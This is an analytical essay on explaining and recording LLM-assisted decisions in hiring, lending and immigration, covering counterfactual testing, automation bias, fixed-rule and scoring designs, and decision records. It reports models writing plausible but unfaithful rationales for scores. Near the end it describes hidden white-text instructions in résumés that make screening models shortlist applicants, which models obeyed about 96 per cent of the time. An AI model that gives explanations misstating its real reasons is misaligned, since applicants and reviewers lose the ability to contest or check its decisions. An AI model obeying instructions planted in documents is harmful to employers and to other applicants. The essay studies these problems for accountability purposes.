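Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrets allowed it to withhold further information from CK. The CJEU accepted that trade secrets and other people's personal data can limit what an applicant receives, but ruled that a company can't decide this for itself. It must give the information it considers protected to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant can see.

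The authority or court has to do this case by case. Austrian law generally denied people access if it would reveal a trade secret, and the CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

Counterfactual explanations make these conflicts less likely. The logistics firm can tell an applicant that the employment gap lowered her score by nine points without revealing its prompt or the model's internal workings. A deployer of a closed model usually doesn't have the provider's secrets, but it can still run edited files through the model and report the results, so the provider's secrecy is a poor reason to give no explanation.

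### Doubts about technical explanations

Research from 2026 raises doubts about how much technical explanations can achieve. Sudjianto and Burakov's simulations showed that the leading reason for a denial can depend on the comparison group, so a lender could struggle to identify a single set of principles that its model "actually applied". The lender can reduce this problem by reporting what it changed and what happened, as in the debt example, instead of claiming to have found the one true reason.

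Another objection, from *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law*, is that an explanation does not justify a decision. Telling an applicant that she lost nine points for an employment gap doesn't show that the firm was entitled to penalise the gap.

Technical explanations are still useful despite the limits this objection identifies. The CJEU linked the right to information to the right to contest a decision, and a person needs to know what counted against her before she can argue that it shouldn't have. An applicant who learns about the penalty for the gap can explain that she was caring for a child, ask a person to reconsider and argue that the penalty disadvantages women, and the firm would then have to defend it.

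## When a person signs the decision

Deployers often answer questions about a model's reasons by saying that a person made the decision and the model only advised. Most employers can say something like this. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, cite a 2024 survey in which only 21 per cent of companies rejected applicants without human review. The claim matters legally, since Regulation B ties the reasons in a judgmental system to what the person deciding reviewed, while the SCHUFA judgment can treat a score as the decision if a lender draws strongly on it. But "a person decided" can describe at least three ways of working:

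| Workflow | What the recruiter does | Whose reasons the record contains |
|---|---|---|
| Drafted reasons | Rejects the applicant, then asks a model to write the reason | The model's guess at her reasons, unless she supplied them |
| Advised decision | Reads the score and rationale, then decides | A mixture of hers and the model's |
| Bulk approval | Approves a list of the tool's rejections | The model's text with her name on it |

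### Reasons drafted after a human decision

Suppose a recruiter rejects an applicant because the cover letter gets the firm's name wrong twice. She makes no notes and asks an LLM to draft the reason. The model has the résumé, the job description and the word "rejected", and it writes that the applicant lacks supervisory experience.

Wang separates predicting a person's decision, writing a rationale for it and explaining it, because a claim to do each needs different evidence. If the model correctly guessed 180 of the recruiter's last 200 decisions, that would show it can predict them. It could do so from applicants' supervisory experience even if she judges them by their letters, as long as experienced supervisors tend to write better letters. If colleagues found the model's draft sensible, that would show it can write a rationale. Even together, these results would not show that the model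 can explain her decisions, only that it is what Wang calls "a successful predictor followed by a persuasive narrator".

One test Wang suggests for telling an explanation from mere narration is to swap the outcome. If the model writes equally good reasons when told that the recruiter invited the applicant, its reasons for the rejection are no evidence of why the applicant was rejected. Veldanda's models easily switched from one outcome to the other, so most drafts would probably fail this test.

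Wang writes about behavioural research, where researchers cannot rely on people's own explanations of their choices. An employer has an advantage because it can collect evidence while the recruiter is deciding. If she notes "got our name wrong twice" and the LLM rewrites that as a polite sentence, anyone can compare the two. A log showing that she never opened the résumé would rule out supervisory experience as her reason.

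A Canadian immigration case went wrong at this stage, or possibly earlier. The immigration department, IRCC, refused an application from a health scientist with a doctorate in the immunology of ageing. Its letter described her work as wiring control circuits and building robot panels, according to Slashdot's *Canada's Immigration Rejected Applicant Based On AI-Invented Job Duties*, which quotes the Toronto Star. A notice in the letter stated that an officer had verified all the AI-generated content and that generative AI had not made or recommended the decision. Her lawyer asked how any human being could have read that description and believed it matched his client (Jamaica Gleaner, 2026).

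The statement about who decided could still be true. Perhaps the officer refused the application on other grounds and the AI only described the job, but then the letter gave the applicant a reason that wasn't the officer's. The statement about verification is much harder to believe. In *AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions*, IRCC states that officers make every refusal after a thorough review and may not use generative AI to support decisions on applications.

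Canadian courts allow officers to use technology to help prepare reasons, but officers must still engage with the central evidence and justify the outcome, according to the International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making*. The scientist could spot the mistake because it was about her own job. If the draft had named a real weakness in her file that the officer never considered, neither she nor her lawyer would have had any reason to doubt that the officer had relied on it.

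### Deciding after seeing the score

A recruiter who sees a recommendation before deciding may adopt it without realising. Wilson and colleagues tested this with 528 people recruited online. For each job, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were qualified and had similar work histories. Two of them were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified, so choosing three qualified people meant taking two from one group and one from the other.

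For high-status jobs, participants favoured the white candidates in about 49 per cent of cases when they saw no recommendations. That rose to 75 per cent when simulated AI recommendations moderately favoured white candidates, and to 90 per cent when every recommendation went to a white candidate. Reversing the bias lowered the figure to 25 per cent when the bias was moderate and 9 per cent when it was total. With moderate bias, participants' choices matched the recommendations almost exactly. People who rated the recommendations as poor quality still shifted towards them in some conditions, so a reviewer's statement that she ignored the recommendation isn't good evidence that she did.

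The design probably makes the effect look larger than it would be in real hiring. Few of the participants were recruiters, and when candidates are equally good, people can follow a recommendation without seeming to pick a worse one. A recruiter comparing a strong applicant with a weak one has more information on which to base the choice. Participants also saw recommendations without rationales.

An experiment with professionals found much less deference, but no better protection against bias. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had performed. Some had no AI advice, while others had advice from a "fair"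 model that ignored gender and nationality or a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The screen showed a grade for every characteristic, so participants could see when gender counted against a woman, and the researchers warned them that relying on the generic model might lead them to discriminate.

Reviewers choosing between two applicants followed the model's advice in 55 per cent of cases, whether or not the model was biased, Gaudeul and colleagues report in a conference summary. Choosing at random would have matched the advice about half the time, so the reviewers were hardly following it blindly. But they didn't filter out the discriminatory advice. The fair model reduced gender bias but not nationality bias, and reviewers overrode it in ways that suited their own preferences. In interviews, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the model.

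Proving that a score swayed one particular reviewer is difficult. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), which examines the Act's oversight duty, concludes that expert testimony is the only viable method for now, partly because people may disagree about what the unbiased decision would have been. An employer can avoid that disagreement by measuring reliance across many files:

reliance = share rejected with a low score attached − share rejected with a high score attached

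Each file goes to some reviewers with a score of 54 and to others with a score of 66. If reviewers reject 72 per cent of files when the score is 54 and 40 per cent when it is 66, the lower score raises the rejection rate by 32 percentage points. That difference would make it hard to argue that the model only advised, though it doesn't show what happened in any one case.

### Whether explanations help reviewers catch errors

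Adding a rationale to the score could help a reviewer notice mistakes, or it could persuade her to accept the score even if it is wrong. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that the research on this is divided. Few people inspect the evidence behind an AI answer, even when they have links to it.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave difficult science and mathematics problems to high-school graduates who mostly could not solve them. Each participant judged eight AI answers, of which four were wrong. There were 25 people in each group:

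| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 60% | 54% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75% | 54% |

The paper's data only weakly support its conclusion that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. Each percentage is based on about 100 judgments, so the rise from 54 to 58 per cent could easily be chance, and even the gap between 58 and 47 could be. The clearest change is that people accepted right answers more often after seeing a one-sided argument. Arguments on both sides look promising, but a larger study needs to confirm the benefit.

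Participants found the one-sided arguments the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, rating 83 per cent of them helpful, compared with 57 per cent for the full reasoning. Yet a different model had written the one-sided arguments afterwards, to defend an answer it had not produced.

The best result for human review comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 people logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with AI answers that were right 60 per cent of the time. People who saw only the answers scored 48.5 per cent and corrected 27.5 per cent of the AI's mistakes. Those who also saw an LLM's explanations scored 72.5 per cent, better than the AI alone, and corrected 47.5 per cent of its mistakes. The LLM's explanations also outperformed ones written by experts.

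In a separate test, however, 27 people solving visual puzzles became more accurate when they saw the AI's answer, rising from 37 to 50 per cent. Seeing an explanation afterwards did not change their accuracy, although they became more confident. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also found no evidence that people who questioned an LLM were more accurate than the LLM alone.

The difference probably arises because a logic question contains everything a reader needs to check the argument. In hiring, a recruiter can check only some of the facts, such as whether the applicant has supervised anyone, and an explanation that points her to the right line of the résumé may help her catch an error. But even a reviewer as good as the best group in these experiments couldn't tell from the résumé and the explanation what had influenced the score.

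Overriding a tool doesn't always improve the decision. Roy and colleagues cite research in which managers who made more exceptions to a hiring test's recommendations hired employees who left sooner. A high override rate is therefore not enough to justify having a person decide, since the reviewers may be careful or merely confident.

### Approving in bulk

For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who used generative AI. Most said they were in charge of their decisions. One called herself "the deciding factor". Another said she could "almost blindly" move forward the 15 per cent of candidates her AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did what she told it. A third said she didn't necessarily need to double-check the candidates her filter removed.

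These accounts come from a small group who had agreed to talk about using AI, so they don't show how common the practice is. But they illustrate how a recruiter can sincerely say that she decides while a tool does the sorting. Being responsible for a decision is different from having reasons for it. The recruiter can properly answer for the agent's choices, but she can't give reasons of her own for why a particular applicant failed.

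Interviewees also described how model-written text enters records that appear to be written by people. One recruiter had a bot summarise a candidate's experience and put the summary in the candidate's scorecard. Another passed AI interview summaries to hiring managers and said people very rarely checked them against the transcripts. A manager who relies on such a summary may make her own decision but base it on facts that a model selected.

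The time spent on each file is a rough test of whether anyone reviewed it. A recruiter who approves 200 rejections in ten minutes has spent an average of three seconds on each, which is too short to assess an application, whatever the record says. Longer times are harder to interpret. In New Canadian Media's *Canada says a human always decides your visa*, an immigration lawyer cites internal figures suggesting that Canadian officers spend under two minutes on each temporary-resident application. Two minutes may be enough to refuse someone who left out a required document, but not to weigh a disputed employment history.

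If the recruiter only signed the list, an accurate record would show that the tool rejected the applicant and the recruiter approved the batch. The firm then has to explain the score by testing the tool, as it would without the signature.

### People also explain themselves after the fact

A deployer could object that this holds models to a standard people don't meet, and psychologists have good evidence that people fall short of it. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who chose between identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the right, but said they chose it for its quality and never mentioned its position.

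In a 2005 experiment on *choice blindness*, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive, then used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. Many didn't notice, and explained why they had preferred a face they had just turned down. A recruiter who opens the wrong file and defends a rejection she never made would be doing much the same.

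A recruiter's account of her own decision can be sincere, plausible and false. Wang accepts this but reaches the opposite conclusion to the objector's. Psychologists treat what people say about their choices as data that needs checking, and the same caution should apply to a model's text. The problem is worse when an LLM drafts the reasons for a recruiter's decision, because its text is a guess at a cause that the recruiter herself may not know.

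A firm can also rerun the same model on an edited résumé to see whether the decision changes. It can't run the same test on the recruiter, who remembers the original résumé and knows that someone is asking about it. Researchers can send edited résumés to many recruiters, but that reveals a pattern across decisions, not the cause of one rejection.

A lawyer can ask the recruiter under oath what she read, whether she noticed the gap, why she interviewed someone with the same weakness, and why her notes differ from her testimony. An applicant uses these questions to try to show that the stated reason was a pretext. The recruiter's answers may be mistaken, but she was there and can be punished for lying. A model asked the same questions has no record of the applicant unless someone supplies the old file, and even then it would compose a new answer rather than remember the decision.

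### Writing reasons of one's own

Making reviewers write a reason seems to improve their decisions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, gave 129 students eight AI suggestions for improving a piece of writing, four of them deliberately flawed. Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 per cent of the flawed ones. Those who also had to justify each choice accepted 41 per cent, but just as many of the sound ones. The task was very different from hiring, but the comparison was randomised and the effect was large.

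The justifications were often poor. Students wrote "it's reasonable" or "worth adding", or repeated the AI's description of the benefits. Some pasted the same phrase for every flawed suggestion. Requiring reviewers to fill in a text box can therefore slow them down without getting them to give a reason.

A reviewer's reasons are her own only if she reads the application itself, with enough time to assess it and the authority to disagree with the tool. She should write down a provisional decision before she sees the score or the rationale, so that there is a record of what she thought without them. Wilson and colleagues' results suggest that she can't reliably judge afterwards how much a recommendation influenced her.

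What she writes should name a fact in this applicant's file and connect it to the job. "Not a strong fit" could go in anyone's file. For the team leader's post, a usable note might read:

> I read the résumé and covering letter at 10:15, before opening the score. She has planned shifts but has not managed staff. The job involves handling disciplinary cases from the first week. I would not interview her.

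She can then read the tool's assessment, check its factual statements against the résumé and add to her note whether anything changed. After that, an LLM can tidy her wording, provided she compares the result with her note and removes any reason she didn't give.

Sometimes the score will change her mind. If she had written "interview" and switched to a rejection after seeing the 54, copying the line about supervisory experience would hide the score's influence. She should write that the score changed her decision and say which point in the rationale persuaded her, if one did. The firm would then know that it also has to find out why the tool produced a 54.

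## Decision processes that make reasons traceable

Counterfactual tests can show why a model gave a particular score, but only for one file at a time and only for the factors someone thought to test. A deployer can avoid much of this testing by changing its decision process. It can limit the model to finding facts, scoring one criterion at a time, working from a shortened file or wording a letter. The process then supplies at least part of the reason for a decision, so the deployer relies less on the model's explanation of itself.

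### Extracted facts and a fixed rule

A model can answer a fixed list of questions about a file and quote the passage behind each answer. Ordinary software then applies the deployer's previously published rule to those answers.

Suppose the logistics firm drops its score out of 100 and interviews everyone who meets three requirements. For the applicant who scored 54, the model and the rule produce this:

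| Requirement | Passage the model quotes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three years in warehousing | "Warehouse operative, 2016–2021" | Met |
| Current forklift certificate | "Forklift certificate, renewed 2025" | Met |
| One year managing staff | None | Not met |

The notice follows from the table:

> We did not invite you to an interview because the job requires at least one year of managing staff, and we found none in your application. You met our other two requirements. If we missed something, please tell us where it appears.

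This is nearly the same reason as in the false rationale, but it is now true because the rule doesn't include employment gaps. The firm has to apply the rule to every applicant, including those without management experience whom it would previously have interviewed, because relabelling its old decisions would not make the reason true.

Anyone can check the quoted passages against the résumé, and software can start by searching it for the exact words. *What Are the Facts?* (2025), which used LLMs to extract passages from criminal-court opinions, found that the models occasionally invented text and that checking each passage against the source effectively eliminated this problem.

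Rejections are harder to check because they usually depend on something the model didn't find. A person has to search the résumé for it, or the applicant has to point it out, which is why the notice invites her to do so.

### Influences on the extraction

Something irrelevant could still have affected what the model extracted. The résumé also includes "planned shifts for a crew of eight", which some readers would count as managing staff. Suppose the model counts it in 31 of 50 runs when the résumé has no employment gap, but in only 9 of 50 when the gap is there. Then the gap is still influencing who gets an interview, even though it isn't part of the rule and the notice describes the rule accurately.

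The firm can narrow the requirement to "has hired, appraised or disciplined staff", which leaves less to interpretation. It can also show the model each job description without the dates, and send unclear answers to a person. It could test whether these steps worked by running the extraction on edited résumés.

It also matters that the firm sets the rule before it sees any applications. Some systems instead have the model write a small program for each case and then run it. Luo and colleagues point out that a hidden factor can influence which program the model writes. The program may then run exactly as written without revealing why the model chose it.

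### What fixed rules do to accuracy

Researchers have compared this design with direct answers from a model mainly in tax law, where the right answer is known. Kordjamshidi, Aslan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoners or Translators?*, gave models short descriptions of taxpayers. The models either answered directly or turned the description into facts for a program in which people had already coded the tax rules. The researchers also changed amounts in the rules and the cases, so that a model could not rely on remembered answers. These are the percentages GPT-5 got right:

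| Question | Model answers directly | Model extracts, rules decide |
|---|---:|---:|
| Tax owed, original cases | 80 | 83 |
| Tax owed, changed rules and cases | 74 | 89 |
| Yes or no, with calculation, original cases | 98 | 95 |
| Yes or no, with calculation, changed rules and cases | 73 | 95 |
| Yes or no, without calculation | 90 | 81 |

The fixed rules were much more robust to changes in the questions. Part of the fall from 98 to 73 may have another cause, since the wrong amounts in the changed questions were within about 5 per cent of the right ones. The last row is more relevant to hiring. It covers questions such as whether someone counts as a dependant, where the hard part is matching a description to a legal category. Using the fixed rules on these questions lowered the score by nine points. Deciding whether a shift planner has managed staff is a similar task.

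A traceable answer can also be wrong. Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested 100 cases from the same collection in *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning*. GPT-5 answered 76 correctly on its own. With hand-coded rules and worked examples of similar cases, it got 86 right and 9 wrong, and the system gave no answer for the other 5. An auditor could follow the program's path to each of the 9 wrong answers. Since people had supplied the rules, those errors probably came from the model's reading of the facts.

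Comparing two methods caught more of the mistakes. When the researchers accepted GPT-4.1's direct answer only if it matched the one from the rules, they got 47 right answers, no wrong ones and 53 cases for a person to handle. A public body might accept that workload for benefit denials, but an employer with thousands of applicants probably wouldn't.

Fixed rules also stay the same until someone changes them. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested models on rules with nested exceptions, such as a requirement with an exemption that another condition can cancel. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented spacecraft-certification law. By April, most of its errors had disappeared, although the model's name had not changed. Two identical applicants could therefore have received different decisions a month apart under the same published rules.

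The researchers' own rule engine, which their company Aethis is deploying, matched the expected answer in every case. This shows only that the software applied the rules as coded. If someone had coded an exemption wrongly, the engine would have repeated the mistake for everyone.

Some information can be extracted from documents without an LLM. *LLM-Based Examination of Eligibility Criteria from Securities Prospectuses* (2026), a study at the German central bank, found that an older extraction method did best on simple items such as currency and principal amount. The LLMs did better on more complicated terms, such as how a bond pays interest.

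### Separate scores with fixed weights

Many criteria are a matter of degree, so a yes-or-no rule doesn't suit them. A deployer can instead have the model score each criterion from 0 to 10 and let software combine the scores:

total = Σ weight × score

Suppose the logistics firm gives supervision a weight of 5, warehousing 3 and written communication 2, and keeps its cut-off of 60:

| Criterion | Applicant's score | Points | Average points just above the cut-off | Shortfall |
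|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervision | 4 | 20 | 30 | 10 |
| Warehousing | 8 | 24 | 21 | −3 |
| Written communication | 5 | 10 | 12 | 2 |
| Total | | 54 | 63 | 9 |

The table shows the firm that supervision lowered her score the most. The firm also had to choose the weights openly, whereas an LLM that gives one overall score applies weights that nobody chose. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026), an LLM marked freelancers down for charging either less or more than the recruiter's target rate, and strongly penalised those new to the platform.

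The software has to calculate the total from the model's criterion scores, because if the model also gives an overall verdict, the scores may not explain it. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) describes a check that finds the formula that best predicts a model's verdicts from its criterion scores. The scores accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts but only 10 per cent for one version of DeepSeek-R1.

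Written criteria make scoring more uniform. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), small and expensive models gave exam answers nearly the same scores when they had a marking guide, and the choice of model accounted for 0.2 per cent of the variation. But most of the benefit came from the official answer in the guide, and a criterion such as "good supervisor" has no official answer.

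### When an overall impression affects every score

The model may form a general impression of an applicant and let it affect the score on every criterion, which is a weakness of this design. Psychologists call this the *halo effect* and had documented it in human raters by 1920 (*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, 2026). The effect makes the table above misleading, because the four for supervision may partly reflect the model's general impression of the applicant.

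A firm can test for it by changing one part of an application and checking whether unrelated scores change. Suppose it rewrites the applicant's covering letter in formal English without adding any facts. Written communication rises from 5 to 8, which is reasonable, but supervision also rises from 4 to 6. Her total goes from 54 to 70, and 10 of the 16 extra points come from supervision, even though the rewrite added no evidence about it. Swapping the name of her university is another good test, since *Institutional Prestige as Geographic Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prestige influenced models' judgments in hiring and credit.

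With many scored files, a firm can also look for a halo statistically. Scores on different criteria naturally rise and fall together, because strong applicants tend to be strong at several things. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, therefore removes that expected pattern first:

leftover = score given − score expected from the work's quality, the criterion and the judge's severity

halo = average correlation between the leftovers on different criteria

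Twelve models scored 977 Brazilian exam essays on five criteria. Their values for halo, the tendency for a judgment on one criterion to influence scores on the others, ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. Scoring each criterion in a separate request roughly halved the median halo for six cheaper models, from 0.31 to 0.16. When models and trained people marked the same English essays, the models' halo was generally no worse than the people's, though Sunkavalli considers that comparison unresolved.

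Separate requests are therefore worth the extra cost. They prevent the model from carrying over an impression from an earlier answer when it scores supervision, but it still reads the file each time and can form the same impression from the covering letter.

A firm should also check that the wording of each criterion affects the model's verdict. It can do this by reversing a criterion, so that the model should now prefer the weaker candidate. If the verdict stays the same, the model is probably not judging by the criterion as written. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) investigates the related problem of whether the wording of the criteria alone hints at a verdict, regardless of the answer being judged.

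Fixed weights don't keep scores stable when the model changes. Sunkavalli found that replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. That would be about 13 points on the firm's scale, enough to reject many applicants who would have passed under the older version. Scoring the same 20 essays with both versions would usually have revealed four of the five version changes in the study.

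Adding up points also lets one strength make up for any weakness. An applicant with no forklift certificate could pass on warehousing experience alone, even if the law requires the certificate. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) warns that simple weighted sums miss such prerequisites. The firm can avoid this by checking essential requirements with a yes-or-no rule before scoring.

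### Removing what should not count

A model can't use a fact it never receives. Public employers already apply this idea to human recruiters by removing names, gender and nationality from applications, as *Beyond the Name* (2026) describes.

Other details can still reveal what the employer removed. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, took 100 neutral résumés without names and added languages, hobbies and activities associated with four ethnic groups in Singapore and two genders. The 18 models they tested could often infer ethnicity and gender, and tended to favour details associated with Chinese and Caucasian men. Languages alone were enough to infer ethnicity. Asking the models to explain their choices did not reduce the bias and may have increased it.

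Removing more details reduces the problem but also removes evidence. The languages an applicant speaks may reveal their ethnicity, but one of them may also be useful in a warehouse where half the staff speak it. The employer has to decide for each job whether to remove such details. If it removes one, the employer can truthfully state that the model never saw that detail, but not that the model could not infer it.

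### Deciding again on the cited facts

Removing facts in advance works only for factors the deployer has thought of. Luo and colleagues developed a method that doesn't require a list. It uses the model's own explanation to decide what to remove:

1. A helper model lists the facts in the input.
2. The main model gives an answer and an explanation, and the helper marks which facts the explanation credits.
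3. The helper deletes every fact that the explanation does not credit.
4. The main model answers again from the shortened input, without seeing its first answer.

The method returns the second answer and its explanation. It keeps the first explanation and changes the input so that the answer has to fit that explanation.

Luo and colleagues tested this on the factual questions with planted opinions, and on questions designed to elicit social stereotypes. They measured the correlation between how much each fact affected the answer and how often the explanations credited it, where 1 is a perfect match:

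| Test and model | Ordinary prompt | Added instruction | Removal method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Planted opinions, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| Planted opinions, Gemma-4-12B | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.92 |
| Stereotypes, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Stereotypes, Qwen3.5-27B | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Stereotypes, Gemma-4-12B | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.82 |

The researchers instructed the models to ignore the user's opinion in the first test and to cite exactly the factors they used in the second. The large gains with planted opinions came from an easy case, because each question had only two parts and the researchers chose questions where the opinion had changed the answer. The stereotype questions were more like a résumé, with several facts about each person, and on those the gains were smaller and the margins of error overlapped.

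For Qwen3.5-27B, the method cut the number of influential facts that the explanations left out from 12 to 6. It didn't reduce the number for Qwen3.5-9B, whose explanations cited different facts as reasons each time it answered the same question. The method also doesn't correct explanations that cite facts that had no effect on the answer. Luo and colleagues got better results on both Qwen models by combining the method with a technique that splits a question into parts and answers each separately.

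In the invented case, the method would delete the employment gap because the rationale never mentions it. Removing only the gap gave the applicant 63, so she might get an interview. But the method would also delete her warehouse experience and her certificate, which the rationale doesn't mention either. The firm would first have to ask for an explanation that covers her strengths as well as her weaknesses.

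The gap could still influence the decision indirectly. If it led the model to cite mostly weaknesses in its first explanation, the second answer would be based on a one-sided file. The method can also lead the model to judge applicants on different facts, such as one on certificates and another on hobbies. An employer that has to treat applicants consistently would do better to choose the list of facts itself.

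### A scorecard decides and a language model writes

Lenders can make the decision with a conventional scorecard and use an LLM only to word the reasons, so that they need to check only the wording.

Take the applicant whose scorecard showed her 40 points short on debt and 25 short on length of employment, but 5 points ahead on length of residence. Suppose the LLM drafts: "Your debts are too high, and you have not lived at your address for long." The lender compares the draft with the list of reasons:

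| Factor | Scorecard | Draft letter | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 40 points short | Cited as a weakness | None |
| Length of employment | 25 points short | Missing | Add it |
| Length of residence | 5 points ahead | Cited as a weakness | Delete it |

The lender checks whether each factor is on the list, whether its direction is right and whether anything is missing. If the letter gives figures or calls one factor the most important, the lender should check those claims too.

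Careful prompting can't replace this check. The small model that Pratama and Tseng audited stated the wrong direction for three factors, even though its prompt gave the direction of each. In their credit model, income raised the estimated risk for about half the applicants and lowered it for the rest, so a writer who relied on common sense about income would often get the direction wrong.

The errors may also affect some groups more than others. *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* examined five LLMs' explanations of 400 unfavourable decisions, 100 from each of four datasets. Certain values in a person's file tended to trigger false statements, and those values were more common in some groups. Using a more faithful LLM removed that disparity. When the prompt disclosed characteristics such as sex or race, the LLMs also gave some groups less explanation or described them more negatively.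 Leaving those characteristics out of the prompt mostly solved this second problem, so a lender should do the same.

A lender may not need an LLM for this. A scorecard with 12 factors needs only 12 standard sentences, which a lawyer can approve once. An LLM is more useful for answering an applicant's questions about the letter, although the lender has to check those answers too.

A simpler model loses some accuracy, but the loss may be small. Pratama and Tseng combined five models into one and tested it on 6,517 loan applications. The combined model ranked applicants better than any single model, but at the cut-off they used, it caught only six more of the 1,422 defaults than a well-tuned random forest, which averages many decision trees. Random forests are also hard to read, so this doesn't show that a points-based scorecard would do as well. But because the gain from a more complex model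 can be this small, a lender should measure it at its own cut-off.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | What it guarantees | What it costs | What it handles badly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted facts and a fixed rule | The result follows from the recorded facts | Coding the rules, and some accuracy on vague categories | Unusual evidence that someone meets a requirement |
| Separate scores with fixed weights | The share of the total that came from each criterion | A request for each criterion, and new checks after every model update | Essential requirements, unless a rule covers them first |
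| A second decision on the cited facts | Facts the helper deleted are absent from the final input | Extra model runs, and criteria that vary between applicants | Facts that are hard to separate, such as dates and experience |
| A scorecard with worded reasons | The points behind every reason | Data on past outcomes, and possibly some accuracy | Covering letters and anything else outside its fields |

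None of these guarantees covers whether the criteria are fair or sensible. A scorecard is usually the best choice for credit decisions, because lenders have records of who repaid and the law requires specific reasons. Public bodies often have written eligibility rules, so extraction suits them. An employer could use a rule for essential requirements and separate scores for the rest. The removal method is most useful as a check on an existing system. If many decisions change once the uncited facts are removed, the rationales were leaving out something important.

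### Where rules fit poorly

Some good applicants don't fit the rules. Suppose someone applies for the team leader's post after six years of running a volunteer mountain-rescue team. She has trained people, organised rotas and removed a member for unsafe conduct. A rule that requires a year of managing staff would reject her, because volunteers aren't staff. A model given the whole application might identify her as able to do the job.

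That flexibility is the main reason to use an LLM. Roy and colleagues observe that applicants can describe similar qualifications in very different ways, so judging them takes more than matching a fixed set of terms. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* also warns that named criteria permit a judge to ignore everything else.

The firm could keep the rule and allow exceptions. A model would read the applications the rule rejected and flag any that deserve another look, and a recruiter could then waive a requirement and record why. Roy and colleagues distinguish recognising that someone meets a requirement, which is part of assessing them, from waiving it, which needs authority. Every rejected applicant would still have failed a stated requirement. But the model might flag applicants with formal covering letters more often, and this hidden influence would then affect the exceptions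 instead of the initial rejections. The firm would therefore have to test the flags as it would test a score.

For some decisions, such as choosing between proposals for a public sculpture, a list of criteria would miss most of what matters. A person should make these decisions and write down the reasons. If the deployer uses a model anyway, the deployer can't learn the reason for a decision from the process and has to test each contested decision individually.

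## What to keep in the decision record

A deployer that has to defend a reason needs evidence from the day of the decision. Most of this evidence is easy to save at the time but very hard to recover a year later. To test a score, the deployer needs the file exactly as the model received it. To rely on a fixed rule, it needs the version in force that day, and to rely on a recruiter's judgment, it needs the note she wrote before she saw the score.

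### A completed record

This is what the logistics firm could keep about the applicant who scored 54, if it tested the score before writing to her:

| Field | Entry for application 8817 | Dispute it helps to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Input | Original résumé file, and the exact text the model received on 2 March at 10:42 | Whether the software misread a date or lost a page |
| Instructions | Screening prompt 7, the job description and the vendor's own instructions, all in full | Whether anyone told the model to count or ignore a factor |
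| Model and settings | Tool version 3.1, exact version of the underlying model, temperature 0 | Whether a later test used the same system |
| Raw output | Score of 54 and all the text the model returned | Whether anyone changed the score afterwards |
| Rule in force | Reject below 60, approved by the head of recruitment on 5 January | Whether other applicants faced the same cut-off |
| Rationale | "Lacks supervisory experience." Model-generated; tests did not support it | What the recruiter read |
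| Tests, 4 March | Average of 20 runs each. Unchanged: 54 (range 52 to 56). Supervisory experience added: 55. Gap closed by extending the last job: 63. All dates deleted: 62 | Which of the tested factors moved the score |
| Reviewer's notes | None before the decision. At 14:20 a recruiter confirmed that the résumé lists no supervisory post | Whether a person made the decision |
| Exceptions | None requested or granted | Whether someone waived a requirement, and had the authority to |
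| Decision | Automatic rejection, 2 March, 10:42 | What decided the case, and when |
| Notice | Full text of the letter sent on 6 March | What the firm told the applicant |

Temperature is a setting that controls how much randomness goes into a model's replies, and zero is the lowest.

This record gives a true account of the decision, even though the rationale in it is false. The firm labelled the rationale as the model's text and put the test results next to it. It also recorded that the recruiter checked one fact, hours after the software had rejected the application.

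Those tests took 80 runs, which may be too many for a firm that rejects thousands of people. The firm can mark the field "not tested". As long as it has kept the input, the instructions and the model version, it may still be able to run the tests if someone complains.

### Inputs, instructions and exceptions

The firm needs both the résumé file and the text its software extracted from it, because the two can differ. Extraction can attach the dates in a two-column résumé to the wrong jobs. The file can also contain text that a recruiter never notices, such as an instruction in white type telling the model to shortlist the applicant. In tests by Roy and colleagues, models obeyed instructions inside résumés about 96 per cent of the time, and protective formatting cut that to under 6 per cent. Without the extracted text, nobody could tell whether the model had received misplaced dates or a hidden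 instruction.

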